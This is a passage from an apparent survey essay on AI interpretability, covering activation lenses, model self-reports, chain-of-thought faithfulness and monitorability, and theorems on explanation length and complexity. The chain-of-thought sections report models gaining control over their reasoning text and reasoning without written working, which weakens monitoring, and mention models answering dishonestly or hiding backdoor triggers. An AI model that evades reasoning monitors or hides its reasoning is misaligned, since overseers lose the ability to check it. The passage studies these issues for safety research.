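When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, it just counted to five. In its middle layers, the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", and neither "halfway" nor "done" appeared in the prompt or the answer. The interventions matter more, because such words are easy to overinterpret. When the researchers suppressed the directions that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In a separate experiment,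 they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding directions undid most of the improvement.

The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, although extensions cover some longer phrases. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The output is also a list of words without grammar, so "reward", "penalty", "odd" and "even" could all appear without showing whether the model associates the reward with odd or even numbers.

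Two later versions calculate the matrix differently. The R-lens replaces ordinary derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation, a different rule for tracing influence backwards, to improve results in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which adopts this change and adds others. Some tokens contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so the J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. Filtering alone could make the lists look better without making them more faithful, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, as an early result, that the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably in their tests than either earlier lens.

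### Asking the model itself

A model might also be able to describe its own state. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by adding a direction for a known concept to a model's activations. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise the result, models can sometimes report the concept. The design is good because the researchers know the right answer and the model can't get it from the prompt. But a report that is only sometimes right is of limited use to someone who doesn't already know the answer. An added concept may also be easier to notice than states that arise in ordinary use.

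A model can reach the right answer but describe its method incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. If it said that it had added 6 and 9, written 5 and carried 1, the explanation would fit the answer and sound natural, since people explain addition that way, but it would be a false account of the computation.

Questioning a model after a conversation has a further weakness, because the model can look over the whole conversation and conclude that it was probably a test, even if nothing in the network represented this at the time. It might also answer dishonestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect NLAs to be less prone to both problems, because a verbalizer sees only one activation and is rewarded in training for describing it fully.

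### Chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can be part of the computation, because the model reads its own earlier words as it produces the next ones. It is faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that lead to the answer, and unfaithful if it leaves out a step that mattered or includes steps that made no difference. One way to test for omissions is to add a hint that gives away the answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is unfaithful.

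Such a test gives a rate for one kind of omission, but no rate covers faithfulness in general, because researchers seldom know every step a model took. Many studies instead measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can recognise particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability is a less demanding standard, since one revealing sentence may be enough even if the text omits most of the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring the reasoning but warns that this approach might not last.

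One encouraging sign was that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, leading models followed instructions about the form or content of their reasoning in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. Control has since increased. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's later results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens: 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure how often a model can change its reasoning text on request, not how often that text is unfaithful. The more easily a model can change the text, the less the text reveals about how it reaches an answer.

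Models also depend less on writing out their working. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

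In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI investigated the causes. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, can give models more control over their reasoning text, as can training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, though they call their measures of unwritten reasoning and control over reasoning text imperfect substitutes for monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without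 writing it down.

None of this shows that models routinely conceal their reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. The Russian business outlet Инк notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. But the direct evidence has also worsened. Astra's model card, quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

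The decline seems to result from choices about design and cost rather than from a theoretical limit. In earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Developers could accept the need for extra computing power, though competition makes this less likely. If they don't, more of the computation will happen where only tools that read activations can detect it.

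### Can words express what a network represents?

Methods that turn activations into text rely on the premise that every internal distinction that matters to a model's behaviour has a short description people can understand. This is plausible for language models because they learn from human writing, and people have words for many of the distinctions that help to predict it. The success of NLAs also supports the premise, since a few hundred words are enough to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation, and editing the words can change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

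The remaining 20 to 40 per cent might be noise, or it might include something important. Some loss is unavoidable when the explanation has a fixed length. An activation with 10,000 entries of 16 bits each takes 160,000 bits to store, while 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 8,300 bits. Most possible activations therefore have no exact description of that length. This theoretical limit matters little if most of the bits don't affect what the model does.

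More troubling evidence comes from the J-lens, which can express only a small set of a model's features in words. Most features lie outside that set. *J-Space*, an article about the lens, discusses an experiment in which an intervention on the lens directions disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish or to reason about that fact. The model still used the fact to process the text. It therefore seems to represent the fact in two ways, and the lens finds only the one that the model can report. "Spanish" is a good description of both, so the lens missed the second representation even though a word for it exists.

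Some information may be harder to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that changes a model's behaviour. The model might be unable to describe its trigger even though other tools can detect it, and an NLA might then miss it too. The researchers call this concern speculative, and it did not cause problems in their investigations. NLAs also can't currently describe the shape of a representation, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, or the algorithm a model carries out over several layers.

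Researchers could recognise a real failure of language. Suppose a probe can distinguish two kinds of activation, and interventions show that the difference affects the model's behaviour. Researchers could give descriptions of both kinds to a reader who hasn't seen the activations. If the reader couldn't tell which description belonged to which kind, the descriptions would have left out an important difference. One failure might only mean that the verbalizer was poor. Repeated failures with longer descriptions and differently trained verbalizers would be better evidence that the distinction has no short description in existing vocabulary.

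Even then, people could invent a word for the distinction and teach it through examples, as they do with the names of unfamiliar smells. If learners could apply the word correctly to new cases, the distinction would become describable. If only another network could apply it, the distinction would be one of the alien concepts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture are few or nonexistent.

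## The trade-off between a short explanation and a faithful one

The counting argument that rules out an exact 500-token description of most activations also applies to whole networks, so some networks have no explanation that is both short and correct.

### More functions than explanations

A function that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible input combinations. It can give either answer for each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are fewer than 2^10,001 explanations of at most 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters of ordinary text. Under fixed rules of interpretation, each explanation can describe at most one function exactly, so fewer than one function in 2^1,038,575 has an exact explanation that short.

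Allowing errors hardly helps. For all but a tiny share of these functions, any 10,000-bit text is wrong for at least 44 per cent of the combinations, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss.

### Trained networks are not typical functions

The counting argument applies to typical functions, those picked at random from the whole set. A typical function's outputs follow no pattern, so a network that had memorised half of them would still do no better than chance on the rest. A network that does well on new inputs must therefore have learned a function that is far from typical.

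In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. They gave networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity by the length of its list of 128 answers after compression. The frequency of individual functions fell roughly exponentially as their complexity increased. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the two effects nearly cancelled in ordinary networks, and simple functions as a group came up about as often as complex ones.

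This preference for simple functions also affects learning. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit all 64 answers, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the other 64. Trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. Starting from more widely spread weights weakened the preference in one type of network, which then did considerably worse on simple targets.

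Two earlier papers support this. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found that the functions random networks were most likely to compute all had low complexity. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proved that a perceptron, a network with a single neuron, has this bias.

Large networks may still have no short explanation. A language model can receive about 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a typical yes-or-no function of those prompts would take about as many bits to write down. A model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each takes 56 billion bits, so it is far simpler than a typical function, but its description is still far too long to read. This counting argument doesn't show how much shorter than 56 billion bits an exact explanation could be.

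### The complexity gap theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f for every input. It depends on the function and not on the size of the network. If an engineer added a million neurons whose effects cancelled out to the lender's network, the file would be much larger, but K(f) would stay the same because the network would still compute "x1 and (x2 or x3)". Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No general method can calculate K(f), so theorems usually refer to it without anyone knowing its value.

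Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the network's function f. The complexity gap theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is that if g were right for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

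The theorem nearly restates the definition, since it amounts to the fact that no exact description is shorter than the shortest one. It holds for every function, including ones everyone finds easy to understand. A user would most want to know whether a particular network has a short exact explanation and how often a shorter one would be wrong, and the theorem settles neither question. Even a huge network may have a short exact explanation, because K(f) can be far smaller than the network's file, and an explanation too short to be exact may be wrong about only one input in a trillion.

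Rao's proof of another theorem, about larger errors, shows that any explanation of a random yes-or-no function is almost certain to be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs if it is up to about 18 per cent as long as the full list of answers. As stated, the theorem covers any explanation that isn't nearly as long as the list. This is too strong, because someone could list 60 per cent of the answers, guess the rest, and be wrong for only about 20 per cent of the inputs. The corrected result is still striking, but it concerns random functions, which trained networks don't resemble.

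### How length grows with the number of inputs

For smooth functions, Rao gives a bound that depends on the number of inputs. Suppose that there are d inputs between 0 and 1, and that the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. One can divide each input's range into m equal parts, which cuts the whole space into m^d cells, and describe the function by its value at the centre of each cell. No point in a cell is further than √d/(2m) from the centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). To keep it below δ, m must be at least

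L√d / (2δ)

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Inputs (d) | Parts per input (m) | Cells (m^d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 50 | about 10^170 |

These cells are enough for any function this smooth, but a particular function may need far fewer. A constant function that always outputs 0.5 can be described by a single number. Rao also gives a lower bound meant to show that exponential growth is unavoidable. As stated, the bound covers every smooth function, so the constant function is a counterexample. Even if the bound held, it would only require the length of the explanation to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

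For the hardest smooth functions, though, explanation length does grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as a counting argument shows. Dividing each of ten inputs into four parts gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells. In the middle of each cell, the function can have either a peak of height 0.125 or a dip of the same depth, which is gentle enough for L = 1. Two functions that differ in some cell are then 0.25 apart at its centre, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2^1,048,576 such functions, the same number as in the example with 20 yes-or-no inputs, and nearly all of them need explanations of about a million bits.

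Real data may make the problem easier. Photographs, for example, fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Rao shows that if the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the exponent is the dimension of the surface. Data with 1,000 inputs that lie on a ten-dimensional surface would have an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000, although the table shows that 10 can still be a large exponent.

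Explanations of a small region can be shorter still. With L = 1, a single number is accurate to within 0.1 for every input within 0.1 of a given point. According to Rao, the explanation's length grows only logarithmically as the region gets larger, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store a separate value for each part of the region.

### Four conditions that cannot hold together

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the model's task. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

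- The task is complex.
- The model performs it well.
- The explanation is short enough for people to understand.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour.

The proof rests on an inequality:

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[length of the explanation for X] + small terms ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

X is an input, Y is a correct output for it, and E is the average over the cases that occur. Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gives Y when it receives X. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. Lengths are in bits.

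The first term, the log perplexity, measures performance. It is 0 if the model assigns all its probability to the right output, 1 if it assigns 1/2, and 10 if it assigns 1/1,024.

Complete faithfulness means that a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output from the explanation, to any desired precision. Without this requirement, assigning each model a number would count as explaining it. The explanation only has to cover one input at a time, and one that covers every input can be shorter by at most a constant. The inequality mainly concerns behaviour, but Suzuki and Wang note that it can also cover a model's internal values if they are treated as part of the output.

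They assume that an understandable explanation must be short, but don't try to define "understandable" any further. So if no short explanation exists, no understandable one does either. They estimate that a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits of text a year. At that rate, reading the weights of a model with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take four years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

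C(Y|X) measures the complexity of the task. It is low if the task is to repeat the question, however long the question is, and high if the correct output contains a lot of information that no short program could derive from the input. Nobody can calculate it for a task like conversation. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is high, citing as evidence that no program wrote good text before large models existed.

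The proof turns an explanation into a program. Suppose a model has four possible answers, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Anyone who knows these probabilities can give the answers the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. An answer with probability Q then has a code of −log₂ Q bits, and in general a code needs only a few bits more than that. A program that contains the explanation and one code can calculate the probabilities, rebuild the list of codes and print the matching answer. This program can't be shorter than the shortest program for that answer, so the explanation and the code must together be at least about C(Y|X) bits long. The small terms cover the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the instructions that interpret it.

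### The bound for a 1,000-token answer

The theorem is correct and covers every kind of explanation, whereas the theorems about attribution cover only certain scores. But the explanation length it requires depends on C(Y|X), which can't be much larger than the answer itself, because a program can contain the answer and print it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer has a complexity of at most about 16,600 bits. The theorem can therefore require an explanation of roughly that length at most, which a person could read in about two minutes at the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use.

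For realistic answers, the requirement is probably much weaker. Suppose the shortest program for an answer is 3,000 bits long, and the model's log perplexity is 2,500 bits because many other wordings would have been equally good. The explanation then needs about 500 bits, or roughly one line of text. The required length grows only with information that the model can predict but that no short program could derive from the question. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the inequality no longer requires an explanation of any particular length if one replaces C(Y|X) with the task's entropy, the lowest average log perplexity any model could achieve.

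A task with only one correct output, a long string with no pattern, shows that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. A model that always returns this string performs perfectly, and any complete explanation of the model must contain the string. Yet nobody would find this model hard to understand, since the explanation is long only because the string is long.

The constant among the small terms can also be large. It depends on the program that interprets the explanation, and that program could contain a lot of knowledge, as a human reader does. If the constant is greater than 16,600 bits, the theorem imposes no constraint for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

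None of this proves that a two-minute explanation exists. A completely faithful explanation has to determine the probability of every possible answer, which could take far more than 16,600 bits. But the theorem doesn't rule out a short one, so it gives little support to Suzuki and Wang's conclusion that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

### Facts that no short program can derive

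The same inequality requires a much longer explanation when it covers many questions at once. A million questions can form one long input, and their answers one long output. Suppose that each answer is one of about a million possibilities, which takes 20 bits to specify, and that nobody could work it out from the question or the other answers. If the model gives every correct answer with near certainty, an explanation of the whole model must be at least about 20 million bits long. That is more than 600,000 words, the length of several novels.

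This is a better reason to expect long explanations, and Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point without a theorem. They note that people know many things about balloons that don't follow from any principle, for example that they are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones. A network that matches human performance has to store many such facts about thousands of kinds of object.

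Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. They argue that the rules of good play in Go have a long tail, so any short list leaves out many that still matter. They expect a system that can do many different human tasks to be even harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

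However, a long list of facts isn't hard to understand. People can know how an encyclopedia works without memorising it. An explanation of a language model might describe in a few pages how the model stores and retrieves facts, and leave the facts to an appendix. Lillicrap and Kording propose a similar division for brains, into compact principles and incompressible data. This division would work only if a network handles most of its facts in the same few ways, which experiments would have to test.

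### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than a trade-off. The paper's main argument relies on expert systems, programs that were popular in the 1980s. Their makers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as IF-THEN rules. These programs did well in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. The argument is:

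1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. Therefore, the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models lie exactly in the part that rules can't capture.

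The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The third step is true only if the term covers every set of readable rules that anyone could write, but the evidence for the fourth step concerns only the rules that people wrote. It shows that specialists could not state enough rules in interviews, but an adequate set might still exist. Someone in 1990 could have argued in the same way that no chess program would ever beat the world champion, because every program so far had been weaker, but one did in 1997.

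A network of ReLU neurons can be described exactly, because it consists of some arithmetic and IF-THEN rules of the form "If the sum is negative, output 0; otherwise, output the sum." Cheng could object that nobody can read billions of these rules, but that objection is about the explanation's length, and the history of expert systems does not strengthen it.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that some of a model's abilities have no full explanation, not that these are the valuable ones. A model that writes code needs to close quotations correctly, for example, and Gao and colleagues explained how their sparse model does this.

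Cheng also makes an argument that doesn't depend on history, using the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has already used. According to Cheng, no number of discrete rules can capture quantities that continuously depend on one another.

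But equations often describe quantities that depend on one another. Each planet's motion depends on the positions of all the others, and Newton's laws describe this dependence in a few lines. The equation x² + y² = 1 also describes a circle exactly, even though Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools and compares them to mosaic tiles, which can only approximate an oil painting. A network on a computer isn't continuous anyway, since it stores every number in a fixed number of bits.

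The starting point is partly right. People often know more than they can tell, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966, and this was a problem for expert systems, whose builders interviewed specialists. Interpretability researchers are better placed than those builders because they can read and change every weight in a network. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable for science and safety, and doubts only that a complete one is possible.

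### Errors that may not matter

The complexity gap theorem and the inequality of Suzuki and Wang concern exact explanations, which few people need. A lender who can tolerate one mistake in eight can shorten "x1 and (x2 or x3)" to "x1". Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, but leave open how long an approximately faithful explanation has to be.

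Rao claims that beyond a certain length, each extra bit of an explanation reduces the error by less than the one before. If this began early, a short explanation could capture most of a network's behaviour. But Rao's theorem doesn't specify the length, and it is trivially true once the explanation is exact and the error is 0. Experiments are more informative. Turner and colleagues found that a small share of the virtual weights in a one-layer model provided most of the benefit, but that share was still millions of weights.

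An explanation's errors may also fall on inputs that never occur. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post about these results, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans, where a simple explanation might be right for every scan a clinic will ever see and wrong only for physically impossible combinations of measurements. The post warns that a new group of patients, a new type of sensor or a deliberate attack could still produce inputs for which the explanation fails. Such an explanation is also of little use to an inspector looking for a hidden trigger, because the trigger may be an input that almost never occurs.

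Rao argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao proves that a short explanation of a sufficiently complex model must be wrong somewhere, but one wrong answer in a trillion could well be negligible. Rao then assumes that the error stops being negligible as the model becomes more complex, although the bound cited for this doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

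Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may place contradictory requirements on complex models. As quoted in *The Explainability Trilemma*, the article requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. This level of transparency doesn't require an exact account of what the system does on every input.

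### Short recipes and long manuals

An exact description of a neural network can be very short and still explain almost nothing. The training code, the data and the random seed together determine the trained network, provided the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time. If a network learns Go only by playing against itself, even the data follow from the rules of the game. The code, rules and seed may then take up less space than a photograph, however large the network is. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure they are an excellent explanation. But someone who wants to know why the network chose a particular move would have to repeat the training, and would only get the same unreadable network.

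Lillicrap and Kording think more highly of recipes (the learning rule, architecture and loss), because people can use them to build variants and predict the effects of changes. A set of weights is of little use beyond the task the network already does. This is a good argument for engineers designing the next network, but a rejected applicant can't learn from a recipe what would have changed the decision.

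*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains why some short descriptions are more illuminating than others. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by copying them in shorthand, but nobody would have understood the planets any better. The paper therefore rejects the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's claim that comprehension is compression. It argues that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related. People can use such a model to predict what they would otherwise have to store separately, so compression is a by-product of understanding.

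They also suggest why human understanding takes the form of a few simple principles. People have to show others that they understand something and teach it, and both are easier with principles they can state quickly. A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so it can compress its data very well and still be unreadable.

Suzuki and Wang could accept all this, since they assume only that an understandable explanation must be short, not that every short explanation is understandable. To the objection that a long explanation might be easy to follow if it is regular, they reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. But this reply doesn't cover long explanations that people understand in parts. A modern operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody can keep them all in mind at once. An engineer can still find the part that causes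 a fault and understand it with the help of short descriptions of the parts it depends on. A manual made up of such descriptions could be much longer than anyone could read, and engineers could still use it to answer most questions about the system.

This works for software because its parts affect one another in a limited number of ways that programmers can describe. The same may not be true of networks, since their overlapping features can interfere with one another. No theorem about length shows whether it is, but researchers can test it by changing one part of a network and checking whether the short descriptions of the other parts still predict what those parts do.

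## What is too hard to compute about a network

The counting arguments about length show that some explanations don't exist. Other theorems concern explanations that exist but would take too long to find or to check.

### Rice's theorem and finite tables

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is about properties of what a computer program computes, such as giving the output 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

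No algorithm can always tell whether a program outputs 0 for every input. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program P ever stops. Someone could write a new program that runs P and then outputs 0, which would output 0 for every input exactly when P stops. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but a neural network with an input of limited length always finishes after a fixed amount of arithmetic. Since a computer stores each input in a fixed number of bits, the network computes a finite table, and an algorithm can answer any question about a finite table by checking every row. The theorem therefore doesn't support the argument people sometimes make that no method could ever establish that a network is safe, because a network is a program and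 safety is a property of what it computes.

The lender's table has eight rows, but a language model given just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^50 possible inputs, far too many to check. The obstacle is therefore time, not Rice's theorem. Even for programs that can run forever, the theorem only rules out a method that works on all of them, so a programmer can still prove that one particular program always sorts its input correctly.

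Undecidability can return when a model generates text without limit, but only under certain conditions. If a model's context is limited to the last million tokens and it always picks the most likely next token, the number of possible contexts is finite. The model must therefore eventually stop or repeat a context, and after a repeat it loops forever. An algorithm can then decide, in principle, whether the model ever writes a given word. If the model can also keep notes in files of unlimited size, a suitable network can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether it will ever write the word. This problem doesn't arise on real computers, because their storage is limited. It also doesn't arise when the number of steps is limited, because running the model for a million steps shows whether it writes the word within a million steps.

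In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) prove that when inputs are real numbers with endless digits, some classification tasks have no algorithm that is right for every input. Suppose a lender approves scores of at least 0.5 and an algorithm reads a score digit by digit. If it has read 0.4999 and every further digit is also 9, it can never determine whether the score is exactly 0.5 or slightly less. They suggest that this limit may make legal requirements such as a right to explanation impossible to satisfy on digital hardware.

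That conclusion is too strong for actual networks, which store numbers with a fixed number of digits. The same paper proves that the non-computability disappears for such numbers, although no algorithm can always determine which rounded values accurately represent the original problem. Boche and colleagues also acknowledge that their notion of trustworthiness, which requires verifiably correct results, is rather strict. For example, an applicant can understand why a score of 0.3 led to a rejection even if no algorithm could classify every score near 0.5.

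### The smallest reason for a decision

Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find, as with a large sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

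One well-studied problem of this kind is finding a sufficient reason for a decision, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any input is left out. For the applicant (0, 0, 0), the lack of an income guarantees rejection. The lack of both a house and a guarantor also guarantees it, though neither would alone. Both reasons are minimal, but the first is smaller. A related problem is finding the smallest set of inputs that could change the decision. For the applicant (1, 0, 0), that set is either the house alone or the guarantor alone.

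| Model with on/off inputs | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest set that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) established the results for trees and networks, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) recount in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For a linear model, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. The lender's rule is equivalent to approving anyone for whom 2x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 3. The applicant (1, 1, 1) has a total of 4 and would lose 2 points without an income, or 1 point without either of the others. One fixes the inputs in order, starting with the one whose loss would lower the total most, until losing all the rest can't bring the total below 3. This gives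 either an income and a house or an income and a guarantor. With a thousand inputs, the method only requires sorting a thousand numbers.

For a decision tree, a proposed reason is easy to check by following every branch that fits it and seeing whether they all lead to the same decision. Removing unnecessary inputs one by one therefore quickly produces a minimal reason, though not always the smallest one. Finding the smallest can require searching through exponentially many sets of inputs. For a neural network, even checking one proposed reason can mean trying every combination of the other inputs. Problems that combine these two searches, one for the set and one to check it, belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most experts believe is larger than NP.

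A strict guarantee may need so many inputs that it explains little, so researchers also study reasons that hold with some minimum probability. These are harder to find. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and consider the approval of (1, 1, 0). With no inputs fixed, a random applicant gets the loan with probability 3/8. Fixing the absence of a guarantor lowers this to 1/4. Because adding an input can make a reason less reliable, a search that removes inputs one by one may stop at a set that isn't minimal. Finding a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

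Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears for some global reasons, which concern a model's decisions on average. One applicant is picked at random, then a second who matches the first on a chosen list of inputs. The list's score is the probability that both get the same decision. In the lender's network, an empty list scores 53 per cent, income alone 81 per cent, income and house 88 per cent, and all three inputs 100 per cent. Adding an input never lowers the score, so an algorithm can start with all the inputs and remove one at a time for as long as the score stays high enough. Given a fixed dataset, this finds a minimal list in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network.

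They also prove that, for a fixed dataset and independent inputs, an algorithm can find a global list whose length is within a constant factor of the shortest. For individual decisions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP. A global list is easier to find partly because it has less to explain. The list "income" describes most of the lender's decisions, but a rejected applicant who has an income can't learn from it what to change. The guarantee also covers only the dataset, and a model can have exponentially many minimal lists.

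### Searching for circuits

Circuit researchers face a similar search inside the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks made only of layers of neurons, a kind of network also found inside transformers. It distinguishes questions about a few known inputs from questions about all possible inputs. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

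| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do some k neurons or fewer give the right output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing k neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching k neurons or fewer produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | polynomial time | open |
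| Which circuit works, and what is one neuron it cannot do without? | polynomial time | open |

Adolfi and colleagues also examined whether restrictions make the hard problems easier. Limiting the number of layers doesn't generally help. Settling for a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest doesn't help either, at least under the five notions of approximation they considered.

The last question in the table asks for a quasi-minimal circuit. One simple way to find one is to delete neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion works, and the last neuron deleted is essential to it. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), deleting b from the lender's network leaves the output unchanged, and then deleting c changes it. The circuit is therefore c and the output neuron, the same one that patching found, and c is essential to it. In a larger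 network, the circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need, because the method guarantees only one essential neuron.

Adolfi and colleagues think popular search programs find quasi-minimal circuits. One such program removes a component whenever doing so has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, which is enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit but probably not to solve the NP-hard problems. If these programs do find quasi-minimal circuits, that would explain why the circuits often contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the data researchers used to find them.

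NP-hardness concerns the worst case. One can choose a network's weights so that it outputs 1 only if its input solves a particular logical puzzle. Checking whether the network ever outputs 1 then means solving the puzzle. A proof of hardness may rely on networks like this, but there is no obvious reason why gradient descent on ordinary text would produce them. Trained networks might also have structure that makes searching easier, such as many interchangeable circuits for the same behaviour.

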